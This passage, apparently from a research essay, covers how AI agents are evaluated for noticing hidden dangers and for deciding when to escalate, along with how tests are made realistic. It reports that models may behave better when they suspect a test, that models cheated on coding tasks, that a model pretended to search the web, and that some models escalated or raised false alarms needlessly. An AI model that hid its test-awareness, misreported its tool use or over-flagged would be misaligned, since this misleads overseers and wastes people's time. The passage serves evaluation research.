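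For contested cases, researchers can grade an agent's reasoning instead of its conclusion. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has marking schemes for 1,000 scenarios, written by 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy. Each scheme has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed every scheme. For the lifts, an expert might give +3 for recognising that passengers could get hurt, +2 for asking whether the legal policy was meant to cover emergencies, and −3 for treating fraud as proven.

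A language model then marks each criterion as met or not. Having one model judge another's moral reasoning is somewhat circular, because the judge may have the same blind spots. The experts' criteria reduce this problem, since the judge only has to check for specific points. Chiu and colleagues compared the judge's marks with those of human experts, and the judge scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy in its worst category. A judge that cost about 80 times as much scored 77.

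A good marking scheme shouldn't favour one side of a dilemma. To test this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the researchers had randomly assigned each case's two conclusions to the sets. If every scheme favoured one side, each set would have contained about half of the favoured arguments, and the averages would still have been similar. Comparing the two scores within each case would be a better check.

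On average, the written reasoning of 14 models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically and 53% of those about identifying what mattered. Longer reasoning tends to meet more criteria, and in some model families the smallest model scored highest, so Chiu and colleagues also report scores adjusted for length. *MoReBench* presents each dilemma explicitly, so it measures how well a model reasons once it knows there is a moral question. The accounts test would have to embed the conflicting policies in ordinary work and apply the marking scheme to whatever the agent wrote.

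Another approach tests consistency, which doesn't require judging the quality of a model's answers. A model should list the same moral considerations for a case with and without morally irrelevant text. In the 2026 experiment with 1,000 cases, Kilov and colleagues used software to measure how similar the two lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61.

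That standard is easy to meet because it mainly rules out answers unrelated to the case. Suppose a model lists ten considerations in the clean version. Nine closely match considerations in the noisy version, scoring 0.85 each, but the tenth is the untested brakes, whose nearest match scores only 0.60. The average is still 0.825, so the model could miss the one consideration that mattered and get a typical score. A model that gave the same generic list every time would score even higher, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. Similarity is therefore useful for detecting answers that change for no good reason, but a test using the lift case also has to check whether the model mentions the untested brakes.

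### Scoring the decision to escalate

When experts disagree about what to do, they may still agree that the agent shouldn't decide alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat this as a comparison of costs. If an agent has a probability *p* of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. Escalating costs a fixed amount of somebody's time. The agent should therefore escalate whenever

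*p* < 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the agent should escalate unless it is at least 75% likely to be right. If ignoring untested brakes is a thousand times as bad as interrupting the safety manager, the threshold is 99.9%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four ordinary tasks, such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt gave a rule of thumb and how often it was right. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. The table shows roughly how accurate the rule had to be for each model to pass only half of its cases to a human.

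| Model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the model would tend to escalate even if it were sure to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold, so a company that switched models could find that its managers received a huge number of questions or almost none. Most models were also overconfident when the prompt didn't tell them how accurate the rule was.

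Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as escalating barely improved its decisions, from 62% correct to 64%. Letting it reason at length didn't help either. Doing both raised the figure to 79%, and the same combination raised GPT-5-mini from 65% to 87%. Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation made its decisions almost perfect, even on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on.

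That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt supplied the accuracy figure and the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without the figure, the trained model made up its own and got about 84% right. These were clear-cut tests of escalation, since an accounts agent wouldn't be told how likely it is to be right about a lift. The main tasks also used a recorded human decision as the right answer. In a contested moral case, researchers could instead use the share of experts who support each option. If experts split six to four, the more popular option has 60% support, so an agent with a 75% threshold should ask.

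### Measuring the gap

Suppose researchers write 400 matched pairs about many different dangers, and an agent behaves well in 90% of the clear versions and 78% of the ambiguous ones.

| | Good when ambiguous | Bad when ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good when clear | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Bad when clear | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

The agent's conduct got worse in 60 pairs and better in 12, so the gap is (60 − 12) ÷ 400, or 12 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

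1.96 × √(60 + 12 − (60 − 12)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.04

The true gap is therefore probably between 8 and 16 points. If the researchers had used 400 clear cases and 400 unrelated ambiguous ones, the margin of error would have been about 5 points instead of 4, because some of the ambiguous cases might just have been harder. A 12-point gap means that the rate of bad conduct more than doubles, from 10% to 22%.

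The 12 pairs that improved may have done so by chance, since a model's output is partly random. Running the clear version twice would show how often an agent's behaviour changes even when the scenario stays the same.

The margin is also accurate only if the pairs are independent. If researchers wrote only 40 stories and made ten variations of each, an agent that missed the danger in one variation would probably miss it in others. With a correlation of 0.3 between the changes within a story, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), from 4 points to almost 8. Writing new stories therefore reduces the margin more than rewording the same ones.

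The gap between one agent's behaviour in the clear-cut and ambiguous versions tests only a level prediction. To test a rank prediction, researchers need to compare the order of many models in the two versions. To test an effect prediction, they could add an instruction such as "safety matters more than speed" to both versions and see whether it improves conduct in both.

### Telling noticing from over-flagging

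Suppose the agent that behaves well in 78% of the ambiguous cases also raises false alarms in 10% of the harmless twins. Another agent catches 90% of the dangers but raises false alarms in 40% of the twins. The second agent looks better if we count only the dangerous cases.

Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say "yes" with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

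d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 78% | 10% | 0.77 + 1.28 = 2.05 |
| Eager agent | 90% | 40% | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 |

The cautious agent is better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. If the company made it readier to speak up, until it also caught 90% of the dangers, it would raise false alarms in only about 22% of harmless cases. (This assumes that an agent's suspicion follows normal curves of equal width for the two kinds of case.)

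The company may still prefer the eager agent if it can't adjust the cautious one. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 real invoices conceal a danger. The cautious agent would catch about 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, while the eager one would catch 9 and raise 396. For each extra danger it caught, the eager agent would raise about 250 more false alarms. Checking those would take about 40 hours at ten minutes each, which may be worthwhile to find a lift with untested brakes. But a manager who gets 396 false alarms may well stop reading the alarms.

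### Making the test look like ordinary work

All these figures could be misleading if the agent realises that the files are fake and behaves better as a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of suspicion. The task may be unusual, as when a bookkeeper finds evidence of a deadly danger. The environment may also look wrong, for example because the invoices all have the same layout or the manager replies within a second.

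Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated coding assistant by copying the tools and message patterns of a real one. They gave it ordinary tasks from their colleagues' work and asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model judged the simulated sessions more test-like than real use, so realistic tools and messages can't hide an implausible scenario.

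Much of this work builds on a tool called Petri, in which one AI model plays the users and the software that another model interacts with. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) used the first version to test 14 models in 111 scenarios. In the next version, a separate model checks each simulated message and asks for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that this check and more detailed scenarios together led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested.

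Anthropic's changes made the scenarios more realistic but also made the cues harder to see. Several models took fewer dramatic steps on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities now came later in the conversation, among mundane material, and some models missed them. An evaluator who saw only the lower rate might think that the models had become more restrained. Testing them on a clear version in the same realistic setting would show whether they were holding back or had missed the cues.

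Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool descriptions and code. They then showed a judge model one simulated session and one real one. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 33% of the time, up from 5%, where guessing would give 50%. The models in these tests could cheat on a programming task, and the added realism did not significantly change how often they did. In a scenario about resisting a shutdown, the real materials didn't help until the researchers rewrote the story, and even then the judge made this mistake only 19% of the time. The judge also tended to suspect real conversations that involved harmful requests. An agent that comes across untested brakes may therefore suspect a test in real use too, which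 would make its suspicion during the evaluation less of a distortion.

According to Anthropic, a later add-on to Petri called Dish runs the tested model inside the real software that surrounds it in normal use. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

Researchers can also build tests from real conversations. They take a past conversation, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. OpenAI described an early version of this method in 2025 and a fuller one in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A detector model classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional evaluations.

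Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses an agent gets from its tools. When that model had aids such as the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, a judge mistook the simulated sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. To combine real surroundings with a controlled moral cue in the lift case, a company could take a real month of its accounts, insert the short visit into one copy and the harmless explanation into another, and simulate the replies to the agent's emails.

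Using real data has drawbacks. Williams and colleagues included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Their main study also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, where an accounts agent would do most of its work. Researchers also have little control over unaltered conversations. They have no harmless version of each conversation for comparison, and they often cannot find out whether a suspicious invoice was really dangerous. A study of the values in models' real conversations would have the same weakness, since a response that misses a moral issue contains no view about it.

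Samples of conversations can also miss rare events. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Researchers have to plant rare dangers to get enough cases to study, but they can't use planted cases to estimate how often the dangers occur.

### Do the scores predict conduct in deployment?

A company that chooses an agent because of its test score assumes that the score helps predict how the agent will behave at work. Ordinary business data can't confirm this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a system meets its owner's goals, and don't validate the alignment claims that developers base on benchmarks. For example, an agent that approved the lift invoice would have completed its task.

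Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, from producing sexual content to lying about its use of tools, and fixed the predictions before looking at the results from real use. They also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, a strong result for predictions of how often a behaviour occurs.

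Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, did about as well overall. The simulation was more useful for predicting large changes. When the rate of a type of forbidden content had risen by at least half or fallen by at least a third, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But it badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, predicting 1.7 times per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

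Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They ranked five OpenAI models by how often each misbehaved in a given way, once with the public chats and once in real use. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, so the public data predicted the ranking in real use moderately well. But the errors in the predicted rates were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the others.

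Sheahan and Carroll also found that 11 models ranked almost identically on WildChat and in Petri's invented scenarios, with a correlation of 0.97. This is encouraging for Petri, but neither ranking came from observing all 11 models in real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly detect common faults, such as making things up, rather than the rare and serious misconduct that Petri is designed to find.

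None of these studies tested whether a model that overlooks a hidden danger in an evaluation also overlooks one in real use. Graders can spot a lie in a transcript, but they may miss the same unremarkable invoice that the agent missed. Waiting for real dangers to become known would also be slow. If one job in 1,000 conceals a danger, researchers would need 100,000 jobs to find about 100 dangers, and a catch rate of 78% would still have a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

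A company could get an answer sooner by planting harmless fake records in its agent's live work. The safety manager would know about them and could make sure that no payment went out and no lift stopped running. Researchers would first score several models on the matched pairs, then count how many planted records each model reported over the following months. The extra work of hiding the cue would be justified if the models that scored best on the ambiguous versions also reported the most planted records, and scores on the clear versions predicted reporting less well.
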